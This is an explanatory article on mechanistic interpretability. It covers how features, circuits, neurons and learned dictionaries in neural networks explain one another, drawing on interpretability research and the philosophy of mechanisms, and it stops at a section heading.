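# Explanatory priority among features, circuits and behaviours in trained neural networks

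## Neurons, features, circuits and behaviours

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by a training procedure. Developers choose the procedure and the data, but they don't write the resulting computation, and for most networks nobody can explain in detail how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain it by identifying parts inside a trained network and working out how they produce its behaviour.

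A researcher may explain a neural network's output by pointing to single units, patterns across many units, a chain of such patterns, or the weights, and it isn't obvious how these explanations fit together. A has explanatory priority over B when A explains B and B does not explain A in the same way. For example, the gears of a clock have priority over the movement of its hands. It is an open question whether anything inside a neural network has this kind of priority over the rest.

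### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score, or logit, to every token that might come next. It starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then adds to that vector, one layer after another, and the running total is the residual stream:

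$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after that layer's attention output is added. The equation omits a rescaling step. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and carries the outputs of earlier layers to later ones. Because each component adds its output to the stream, researchers can ask what each one contributed.

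Attention heads move information between positions in the text. In "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", a head at the final position can bring forward information about "Mary". MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. An MLP layer multiplies the stream by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the stream. Each number between the two matrices is a neuron.

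That separate treatment makes neurons look like natural units, since the network's own arithmetic singles them out. It doesn't single out the individual numbers in the residual stream, because one could rotate the whole stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Neurons also have to share the stream's dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the upstream neurons outnumber those dimensions a hundred to one, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out.

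### Features, circuits and behaviours

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed weighting of the numbers at some point in the network. Definitions vary, and some researchers keep "feature" for the property and call the internal direction a "latent". In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The text that activates it most strongly is almost all about the bridge, while text about similar bridges and other monuments activates it more weakly. According to Anthropic, which built the model, the feature also responds to discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and to pictures, although the researchers had searched for features using only text.

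A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that researchers consider responsible for some behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses an invented teaching example that is much simpler than real circuits. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer, which has both words available at that position, raises the logit for "Prize". The circuit is the head, the neuron and the connections between them.

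The behaviour in that example is the regular completion of the phrase. More generally, a behaviour is a regularity in the outputs over a stated set of inputs, and the set is part of the definition. For sentences built on the John-and-Mary pattern, the behaviour is picking the name that occurs only once. An explanation of this behaviour may not apply to other sentences that mention two people. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes research into circuits for a whole capability, defined by a dataset of queries, from research into the circuit behind a single answer.

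Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so neurons cannot simply serve as the features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A high-dimensional space has room for enormous numbers of nearly perpendicular directions, and features stored along them interfere only a little if few are active at once. Each neuron then takes part in many features. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for one feature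 only, the average prediction loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$; if it fires for two, the loss drops to $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training would therefore favour the polysemantic neuron. As of 2026, researchers still disagree about how to interpret polysemantic neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are directions that cut across neurons, researchers need a way of finding the directions. The commonest tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller model that learns to rebuild the first model's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. For an activation vector $x$ it computes

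$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In words: reconstruction equals decoder times sparse code plus bias. Each column of the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one learned feature, and the matching entry of the code $f(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training lowers the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the size of the code, and the penalty drives most entries to zero.

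The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has about 34 million entries, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Their SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could lie outside the learned features. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active over a sample of ten million tokens.

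A transcoder has the same equation and a different target. Its input is the input of an MLP layer, and training pushes its output towards that layer's *output*. An SAE describes the activations at one place; a transcoder imitates a step of computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain why one would want that. Suppose patching (explained below) shows on one input that a feature for Polish surnames, located before an MLP layer, helps switch on some feature after it. Would English surnames do the same? Are there inputs where the Polish feature fires and the later one stays silent? With SAEs the path between the two features runs through very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the link changes from input to input. Between transcoder features in different layers, the direct contribution of the earlier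 one to the later one splits cleanly into

$$\text{activation of the earlier feature} \times (\text{its decoder vector} \cdot \text{the later feature's encoder vector})$$

The first factor depends on the input, while the second is a fixed number that can be calculated from the weights of the trained transcoders. By a similar calculation, Dunefsky and colleagues found which tokens directly excite one feature in the small language model GPT-2, without running any text through it. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature seems to respond to mainly Polish surnames. In a blind comparison on another model, they found a readable pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features, so changing the target did not visibly make the features harder to interpret. However, the fixed number is a property of the transcoders, and it applies to the original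 network only as far as they imitate it well.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Looking at what activates a part cannot show what the part does. For that, researchers intervene.

Researchers ablate a component by overwriting its activation with zero, or with its average over a dataset, and checking how the network's behaviour changes. Heimersheim and Nanda think the average is slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for the network. Ablation is imprecise because a component may matter to an answer by carrying the subject, the language or the sentence type, and removing it disrupts all of these at once.

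Patching is more selective. To find where a model processes the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one component's activation replaced by the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Patching doesn't detect components whose activations are the same on both prompts, even if the answer depends on them.

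The direction of patching also affects which components appear important, even when both experiments are done correctly. Putting activations from an altered prompt into a run on the original one (noising) tests whether a component is necessary. Putting original activations into a run on the altered prompt (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. On the toy Nobel circuit, noising identifies the embeddings of both words, the head and the neuron, while denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head is not enough while "Peace" is still corrupted, whereas the neuron's restored activation already reflects everything upstream.

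Steering strengthens or weakens a feature while the model runs. When Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude's responses began to focus on the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature can affect the output, but weaker evidence about what it does on an ordinary prompt, without amplification.

### "Zoom In" and its three claims

The debate starts from an ordering that is older than most of these tools. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier that predates the transformer. A convolutional network applies the same small grids of weights at every position in an image. They claimed that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions, that circuits are features connected by weights, and that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, which they called universality.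 They labelled all three claims speculative and modelled them on Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, noting that Schwann's last claim was badly wrong.

Curve detectors are the plainest case. These neurons, in an early layer, respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. Their main inputs are simpler curve detectors and line detectors in the layer before. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each earlier detector to each later one. When the two respond most strongly to similar orientations, the positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the later neuron adds up evidence for small, correctly oriented pieces of curve along an arc. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights and suppress it. The next layer uses the curve detectors to build detectors for complex shapes and 3D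 geometry. To check their account, the researchers set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the result behaved much like the original.

The dog-head detector is a higher-level example. Over several layers the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Neurons at the end of the pathways respond to heads facing either way. The weights make units for a head with a neck respond to the head only when it is on the correct side, which is evidence against a simpler design that would respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The essay also mentions more direct routes by which information about parts of heads reaches the later detectors, so the two pathways are not the whole mechanism.

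In both examples, simpler features explain more complex ones. Detectors for lines and small curves explain curve detectors, and detectors for eyes, snouts and fur explain dog-head detectors. The weights determine how the simpler features combine.

The car detector begins the same way, as a neuron that responds to windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of giving it a neuron of its own. Olah and colleagues named this superposition, and reasoned that it saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. It also rules out the simplest version of the first claim, that features are just neurons. They acknowledged that superposition makes circuits harder to study, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single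 weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

SAEs later resolved some of this. Gorton (2024) applied them to the same network in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. The 2020 essay had described the curve family as spanning every orientation, but Gorton found gaps between the neurons, and SAE features that filled several of them. The SAE split one neuron, known to respond to curves in two very different orientations, into a left-curve feature, a right-curve feature and a third feature that still responded to both. As Gorton raised the sparsity penalty, the third feature shrank and the other two grew, which is consistent with the suspicion that the third was an artefact of the SAE. This change also means that the list of features depended partly on a training setting.

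The essay called the evidence for universality anecdotal. Curve detectors and a few other low-level features had been found in networks such as AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. Six years later, Barez and colleagues find support for the claim that similar features, circuits and algorithms recur across models, but less for the stronger claim that internal representations converge.

### What the ordering leaves open

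"Zoom In" defines a circuit as a set of features plus the weights between them, so features come first by definition. But three of its seven arguments that the curve detectors really detect curves rest on circuits: how the weights build the detector, which later features use it, and the handmade copy. If it takes a circuit to establish what a feature is, then circuits partly explain features. The field also has no settled account of what a feature is. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that satisfying formal definitions remain elusive, and Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

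It is also unclear whether circuits consist of features. A forum thread titled *What is a circuit?* distinguishes two definitions that researchers tend to conflate. A circuit can be whatever subgraph ablation shows to be responsible for a task, or it can be a sequence of operations on features. Circuits of the first kind often have attention heads and whole MLP layers as nodes, but Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks don't naturally divide along those lines, since heads can be polysemantic too. They also object that SAE features are directions in the activations, while the mechanisms that compute them lie in the weights and nonlinearities. This objection applies to the second definition, and it makes the weights another candidate for the bottom level.

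Olah and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that statements about circuits are much smaller in scope than statements about a model's behaviour. They hoped, but had not shown, that with enough effort the larger statements could be broken down into smaller ones. Their most elaborate example, the dog-head circuit, spans four layers of an image classifier. Even when researchers have found a circuit, the reduction is hard to check, because a real causal pathway may be one of several that produce the same behaviour. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one token, while many of the behaviours people care about unfold over hundreds.

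## What it means for one component to explain another

The claim that line detectors explain a curve detector can mean several things. The network computes the line detectors first. Changing them changes the curve detector. They may also have formed earlier in training, or they may simply give the shortest account of what the curve detector does. These claims need different evidence, and some can be true while others are false. There are at least five senses in which A can have priority over B:

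- Part to whole: A is a part of B, and B works the way it does because of how its parts work together.
- Upstream to downstream: the network computes A before B and uses A to compute B.
- Dependence under intervention: changing A changes B.
- Order of formation: A took shape before B during training, or B could not have formed without A.
- Economy of description: an account of B in terms of A is shorter than the alternatives.

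The induction circuit, a small circuit found in transformers, helps to distinguish these. It continues repeated patterns, so that after "A B … A" the model predicts B. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position, so B's position also carries information about A. In a later layer, an induction head at the second A uses that information to attend mostly to B's position, and copies B from there to the output.

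### Parts and wholes

The part-to-whole sense comes from the philosophy of biology. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces regular changes from a starting condition to an end condition. When one nerve cell signals to another, the entities include neurotransmitter molecules and receptors, and the activities include diffusing and binding. A full explanation links every stage to the next through some activity. If nobody can name the activity, the explanation has a gap. The paper's example of such a gap is a diagram of protein synthesis that the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew in 1953. The diagram showed where the energy came from and where synthesis took place, but nothing in it could put the amino acids in the right order.

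According to *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024), interpretability researchers often locate a neuron or circuit that affects a behaviour without specifying what operation it performs. One study of factual recall found that locating where a model carries a fact, such as in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, does not mean that editing there will change the fact effectively.

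Mechanisms also nest inside each other. The opening of a sodium channel is a step in the depolarisation of a nerve cell, which is a step in signalling between cells. Machamer and colleagues observe that such descriptions "bottom out" at whatever a field treats as unproblematic. For molecular biologists in 1999 this meant molecules and ions, and they rarely had reason to go down to quantum mechanics. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies this to deep networks, where practical considerations and the interests of the people asking would likewise set the lowest level. If so, the "fundamental unit" of a neural network depends partly on where researchers agree to stop. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether a network has one true decomposition at all. In their view, lower-level mechanisms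 need not be more important or real than higher-level ones, and the best way to divide up a network may depend on whether one wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

Parts explain wholes without causing them. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, use the philosopher Wesley Salmon's distinction between etiological explanations, which cite earlier causes, and constitutive explanations, which describe what is inside the thing itself. When a roundworm backs away from a touch on the head, an etiological explanation cites its evolution and development, and a constitutive one describes the neurons that carry the signal from its head to its muscles. A cause has to be distinct from its effect, so the rising phase of a nerve impulse can cause the falling phase but not the impulse as a whole. Similarly, the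 previous-token head affects what the induction head does, but neither head causes the induction circuit to run, because their activity is part of the circuit's running.

### Causes and interventions

Most of this literature bases its causal claims on the philosopher James Woodward's interventionism. On this view, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probability distribution, while all other variables in the system stay fixed (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). The relation has a direction, so if X causes Y but Y does not cause X, intervening on Y does not change X.

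The direction of influence is easy to find in a transformer because, within a single pass, changing layer 3 can affect layer 10 but not the reverse. The architecture determines which components are upstream, so experiments only have to show whether an upstream component makes a difference, and how much.

Being upstream does not make a component the best explanation. The token embeddings are upstream of every other component but explain very little about any particular behaviour. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports, from research in psychology, that people tend to favour causes close to the outcome. In the toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", this tendency would lead people to pick the neuron that raises the logit for "Prize", while a preference for upstream causes would lead them to pick the head that fetched "Nobel".

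### Mutual manipulability and its critics

How would one show experimentally that a component belongs to a mechanism? In 2007 Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability, which Baumgartner and Casini (2025) describe as a widely received account of how components constitute a phenomenon. A component belongs to the mechanism for a system's behaviour if

1. the component is part of the system,
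2. some change to the component's activity changes the behaviour, and
3. some change to the behaviour changes the component's activity.

If ablating an induction head makes a model worse at continuing patterns, and getting the model to continue a pattern activates the head, then the head passes the test. But these two experimental conditions are symmetric, so they don't establish whether the head explains the behaviour or the behaviour explains the head. The only asymmetric condition is that the component is part of the system, which researchers have to establish in some other way. This is easy for an attention head but harder for a learned feature, which belongs to a second model.

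Critics object that the test is incoherent. An ideal intervention on X with respect to Y changes Y only through X. Nobody can intervene like this on a whole with respect to its parts, because changing how the worm moves already involves changing the muscles and neurons that move it. According to *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, experimenters can manipulate the higher and lower levels of a mechanism only through common causes. These "fat-handed" interventions affect both levels at once and, without further restrictions, leave open which parts constitute the phenomenon. Romero (2015), in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, finds an apparent contradiction among three popular views: Woodward's theory, Craver's test, and the principle that parts and wholes don't cause each other. Romero resolves it by treating experiments across levels as fat-handed interventions,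 which don't require the levels to cause each other.

Craver and colleagues revised the test in response. They treat a behaviour as a process with an input and an output, such as a tap on the worm's head and the worm's backward movement. On this account, a component is relevant because it lies on the causal path from input to output, a relation called "causal betweenness". In one experiment, an experimenter can start the process at its input and record what a component does. In a second, the experimenter can change the component and record the output. The revised test also requires the two experiments to match.

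This version suits neural networks. In the Colosseum example, we cannot intervene directly on the behaviour of naming the right city, but we can intervene on the input by changing the landmark in the prompt, or on a component by patching it. However, Şerban (2026) argues in *Rethinking interlevel experiments* that the revision reduces the relation between a mechanism and its parts to causal mediation. If that is right, experiments on parts and wholes give only causal evidence and cannot establish a separate part-to-whole priority.

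### Two networks with the same behaviour

Causal evidence has its own difficulties, which a network with two hidden units is enough to show. The input $x$ is 0 or 1. Two threshold units, $u$ and $v$, each copy it, so $u = v = x$. The output $y$ is another threshold unit, in one of two versions:

$$y_{\text{either}} = 1 \text{ if } u + v \geq 1, \qquad y_{\text{both}} = 1 \text{ if } u + v \geq 2,$$

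and $y = 0$ otherwise. Now set $x = 1$, so that $y = 1$ in both versions, and ablate units by setting them to 0. The effect of an ablation is the drop in $y$:

| Units ablated | Effect if the output needs either unit | Effect if the output needs both units |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 0 | 1 |
| $v$ | 0 | 1 |
| $u$ and $v$ | 1 | 1 |

The "either" network needs at least one of its two units, but it can work without either one alone. A researcher who tested the units one at a time and discarded every unit with no effect would discard both, leaving a circuit that produces nothing. In the "both" network, each unit is necessary, and the individual effects add up to 2 even though the output can fall by only 1. So an ablation effect measures what a component contributes while everything else stays in place, not its share of the behaviour.

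The term "necessary part" is therefore incomplete unless we specify what happens to the other parts. Woodward's definition, as given above, has the same gap because it holds the other variables fixed without specifying their values. In the "either" network, changing $u$ decides the output when $v$ is fixed at 0 but has no effect when $v$ is fixed at 1. If $u$ has to change $y$ at only one fixed value of $v$, then $u$ is a direct cause of $y$ in both networks, even though ablating $u$ alone has no effect in the "either" network.

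The results reverse if we start from $x = 0$, where everything is off, and switch on $u$ alone. The "either" network now outputs 1, and the "both" network still outputs 0. This is a simple example of the difference between noising and denoising. Each unit is sufficient in the "either" network and necessary in the "both" network, and a researcher needs both kinds of experiment to tell which network is which.

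Observing the networks without intervening would never distinguish them, because both compute $y = x$ and their hidden units take the same values on every input.

Real networks contain cases close to the "either" network. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. Each training sequence showed two images of handwritten characters with a label after each, followed by a query image from the same class as one of the two. The model had to give the matching label. Labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the model had to find the answer in the context instead of memorising it. It reached 99.99% accuracy.

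Several heads in the second layer became induction heads. Ablating any one of them made almost no difference, except for the strongest, Head 3, whose removal lowered the model's score by about one percentage point. When the researchers switched off every other head in the layer, the model still scored about 98%. It did about as well with Head 3 off and the weaker heads on. Singh and colleagues warn that removing components one at a time can lead researchers to dismiss parts that do perform the function. In larger models, later components may also change their activity to compensate for an ablation, which further complicates the results.

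### Order of formation

Biologists often explain an organ by how it develops, and a part of a neural network can be explained by how it forms during training. How a part forms is a separate question from what it does in the finished model. The order of the layers also constrains these explanations less. Training passes error signals backwards through the network, so a later layer can influence how an earlier one develops.

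The handwriting model's accuracy first stuck at about 50%, because the model had learned to choose between the two labels in the context but not which one was correct. Then performance improved suddenly as the induction heads formed. To find out why, Singh and colleagues clamped parts of the computation: they supplied the correct activations for those parts from the start of training and let the rest learn. They clamped activations because fixing the weights gave misleading results. Networks trained from different random starting points store the same information in different directions, so a new second layer can't easily use the output of a first layer from another network.

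A toy model guided the experiments. Three vectors, $a$, $b$ and $c$, have to learn target values by lowering the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a^{*}_i\, b^{*}_j\, c^{*}_k - a_i\, b_j\, c_k\right)^2$$

where the stars mark the targets. Only the product counts. While $b$ and $c$ are near zero, improving $a$ barely lowers the loss, so all three learn slowly at first and then improve together in a rush. If $b$ and $c$ start at their targets and stay there, $a$ learns smoothly. A smooth curve under clamping therefore suggests that the remaining computation has no further interacting pieces.

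In the transformer, supplying a perfect previous-token attention pattern changed little, but supplying the whole first-layer computation shortened the sudden improvement from about 200,000 iterations to about 75,000. When the researchers also supplied the matching step, so that the induction head always found the right label, the model smoothly learned to copy labels. They concluded that three sub-circuits have to come together: one that looks at the previous token and copies it forward, one that matches the query to it, and one that copies the label to the output. Earlier work had suggested the first two but often assumed that copying was easy.

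This finding was about joint dependence and did not put the three sub-circuits in a fixed order. Which one delays the others depends on the data. With more image classes, matching took longer to learn but copying did not, while more labels made copying much harder but not matching. When the researchers trained the network with only one second-layer head at a time, every head could learn the task, but the heads did not succeed in the same order as they emerged in the full network. The second head to emerge there was among the slowest on its own.

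The experiments also show why saved snapshots of a network are weak evidence about how its circuits form. In snapshots from ordinary training, copying seemed to emerge suddenly, like the larger circuit it belongs to. Only clamping showed that the network learns copying smoothly once the matching step is in place.

A second paper from the same group, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), found that parts of a model formed in the reverse of the order in which they compute. It used a similar small transformer but kept each image's label the same throughout training, across 12,800 classes. The model could therefore either read the answer from the image–label pairs in the context or memorise which label belongs to which image. It first learned to read the answer from the context, then largely switched to a hybrid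 strategy in which it recalled the memorised label, but only if that label appeared somewhere in the context.

Both strategies used the same second-layer heads, but the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. To test this, the researchers took snapshots from throughout training and replaced their second layers with the final one. Snapshots from after the initial plateau behaved almost as before, so the second layer had already settled by then. When the researchers held the first layer fixed from a given point, the behaviour stopped changing from then on.

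The two strategies also helped each other, which is why the paper uses the game-theory term "coopetition". On data that only context-reading could solve, the network struggled to learn, but it learned quickly when given a second layer from a network that had ended up with the hybrid strategy. That layer might still have carried traces of that network's earlier context-reading phase, so a stricter test used second layers from a network trained only on data suited to the hybrid. These helped too, but only if they came from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. So the strategy that dominates later helps to explain why the earlier one appeared at all. Both papers study very small networks on artificial tasks, although one prediction also held in 12-layer transformers, where making the example in the context identical to the query image kept context-reading from fading.

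### Economy of description

Economy differs from the other senses because it compares descriptions of components, and the same component can have a short or a long description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect explanation to compression. On their account, people understand a set of observations when they have something shorter from which they can reproduce the observations or predict new ones. They add that compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file doesn't generally give more understanding than the original.

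"Shorter" also has several meanings. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), distinguishes the number of entities in an explanation, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can favour different explanations. An account that uses three learned features has fewer entities than one that uses ten neurons. But each feature is a direction with a number for every dimension of the activation space, possibly thousands, while a neuron needs only its index. The account that uses features may therefore need more bits, unless one treats the dictionary of features as background knowledge and leaves it out of the count.

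It also matters what the explanation is for. In the 2025 experiments, a description of the first layer is enough to explain why the model changed strategy, since the second layer hardly changed. To explain how a label reaches the output, the second layer is the natural place to start. The five senses order the two layers of this one network as follows:

| Sense of priority | Which layer comes first? |
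|---|---|
| Part to whole | Neither: both are parts of the same circuit |
| Upstream to downstream | Layer 1 |
| Dependence under intervention | Layer 1: layer 2 depends on it, and not the reverse |
| Order of formation | Layer 2 settles first |
| Economy of description | Layer 1 for the change of strategy, layer 2 for how the label reaches the output |

This network depends strongly on the first layer's contribution to what the second-layer heads copy. Removing that contribution lowered accuracy on a test of the hybrid strategy from 98.7% to 59.3%, where guessing gives 50%. But the task doesn't require two layers, since a one-layer model can also learn the hybrid strategy. The intervention therefore shows what this network depends on, which may be more than the task requires.

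Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network's learned structures contain a single correct, idealised explanation of its behaviour, and that a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches this one step by step. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single true decomposition. Two research groups have produced apparently valid explanations of the same algorithmic task whose mechanisms contradict each other. This favours Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view, because accounts at different levels can coexist but contradictory accounts of the same mechanism cannot both be true. However, their formal definition of faithfulness compares an explanation's intermediate values with the network's activations on a set of inputs. The "either" and "both" networks have identical activations on every input, so the definition would wrongly count a description of one as perfectly faithful to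 the other.

### The explanatory object as a hypothesis

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, try to set out what each kind of evidence supports. They draw on cases from neuroscience and machine learning and propose five principles. They also warn, for all five, that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it. The outcome of a patching experiment, for example, can change with how researchers corrupt the prompt and which score they use.

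Hu and colleagues' first principle is to treat the choice of explanatory object, whether neuron, feature, circuit or something larger, as a hypothesis. A researcher who looks for neurons will tend to find neurons, and may then assume that the behaviour is organised at that level. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read task variables from a population of neurons after excluding the individually selective ones, so other neurons also carried that information. But some single units in artificial networks do change the model's behaviour when researchers manipulate them. The practical advice is to test the neighbouring levels, by checking whether a computation found in a selective unit also exists across the population, and whether a few units would be enough to produce what looks like a population-wide structure. On this view, the claim in "Zoom In" that features are the fundamental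 unit should be tested for each behaviour.

Another principle separates information that a network represents from information that it uses. Millière and Buckner illustrate the difference with block letters thrown into a pond. A powerful enough decoder might recover the word they spelled from the ripples, but the pond does not use that information. Similarly, researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object.

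Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role, because researchers may know that a network uses a component without knowing what it does. Silencing a song region in a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts the bird's singing, but the bird recovers after a permanent lesion there. The immediate effect came from disrupting downstream circuits, so it was poor evidence of what the region itself does. To identify a component's role, researchers should state what operation they think it performs, then predict which quantities an intervention should change and which it should not.

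The first layer of the 2024 handwriting model shows how this works. Singh and colleagues ablated two groups of heads while preserving either where the second layer attended or what it had available to copy. The percentages are the model's accuracy:

| First-layer heads ablated | Second-layer attention preserved | Second-layer values preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
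| The other five heads | 34.27% | 99.32% |

An ordinary ablation could show only that both groups matter. Here the previous-token heads matter because they help the second layer find the right position, and the others because they affect what it copies from there.

We can know each component's role without knowing how the roles depend on one another, which is the subject of the fourth principle. When mice prepare a movement, both halves of a region in the motor cortex show preparatory activity. After researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity recovered quickly. After they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the end of the delay that precedes the movement. Each half can sustain the activity and restore it in the other. Neither toy network has this arrangement, and researchers could not have established it by silencing only one half.

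The last principle is to look for what stays the same across conditions and then reconsider the original choice of object. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that circuit-level algorithms stay relatively consistent across training and model size while the components that carry them out change. Individual features can also differ between separately trained SAEs even though the subspaces they occupy recur. Both findings favour the higher level of description, but a description can be stable because it leaves things out. "The output copies the input" is true of both toy networks only because it omits the wiring that determines what happens when one unit fails.

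## Choosing the basic unit: neurons or learned features

Hu and colleagues propose that the choice of explanatory object is a hypothesis. The two main candidates for the bottom level are neurons and learned features. From 2023 most of the field worked with learned features, but in 2026 several groups argued for going back to neurons.

### Three uses of "feature"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "feature", which researchers use in at least three ways.

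The most ambitious use of features treats them as the primitives of the algorithm that the network runs, like the variables in a computer program. Interpretability would then resemble decompiling software. This assumes that there is one algorithm to recover, and the primitives are hard to identify even in tiny networks. For example, researchers found that the MLP layer of a small network trained on modular addition (adding as on a clock face) multiplies sines and cosines. One guess was that it does this by taking the difference of two squares, since $xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$. Later work showed that it approximates an integral instead.

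In practice, researchers usually use "feature" in a weaker sense, to mean a salient property of the input that the network represents and that they can manipulate to change the output in a sensible way. The Golden Gate Bridge feature meets this standard whether or not any algorithm in the network includes a step that checks if the input is about the bridge.

Theorists often assume that features exist. A typical toy model of superposition receives a ready-made list of features as input, and researchers study how it compresses them into fewer dimensions. This shows how a network could store features if it had them, but it is not evidence that language models have them.

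### Eggs and cubes

A toy example shows how much these uses can differ. A vision model learns from twenty pictures to name four kinds of object: red eggs, red cubes, blue eggs and blue cubes. One layer represents whether the object is red and whether it is a cube, and the next layer uses both properties to choose the word. How many features does the earlier layer have?

The obvious description has two features, redness and cubeness. Another has four, one for each kind of object, and a third has twenty, one for each picture. All three reproduce the model's answers on the twenty pictures, but they differ in what they predict about interventions and new pictures. If redness is a variable that the next layer uses, switching it on should change "blue egg" to "red egg" and "blue cube" to "red cube". In the four-feature description, these two changes are unrelated. The twenty-feature description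 makes no prediction for a new picture.

Training an SAE on this layer doesn't necessarily recover the two properties. Let $r$ and $k$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for redness and cubeness, so that a red cube has the activation $r + k$. An SAE with one entry for each property rebuilds this activation with two active entries of strength 1, so its sparsity penalty is proportional to $1 + 1 = 2$. If the SAE also has an entry for red cubes that points along $(r+k)/\sqrt{2}$, it can rebuild the same activation with that entry alone, at strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours the extra feature even though the next layer uses only colour and shape.

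A real layer would also represent minor properties, such as a furry or translucent surface, which would make each picture's activation slightly different. A wide enough dictionary could then do best by giving every picture its own entry. So as the dictionary grows, its number of features may go from two to four to twenty, while the network stays the same.

The longer lists are still useful. Software testers often divide inputs into classes that a program treats alike and test one case from each, and object features would allow the same approach. If a network has memorised celebrities' birthdays, there may be no better description than a list of those birthdays.

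### Dictionaries of different sizes

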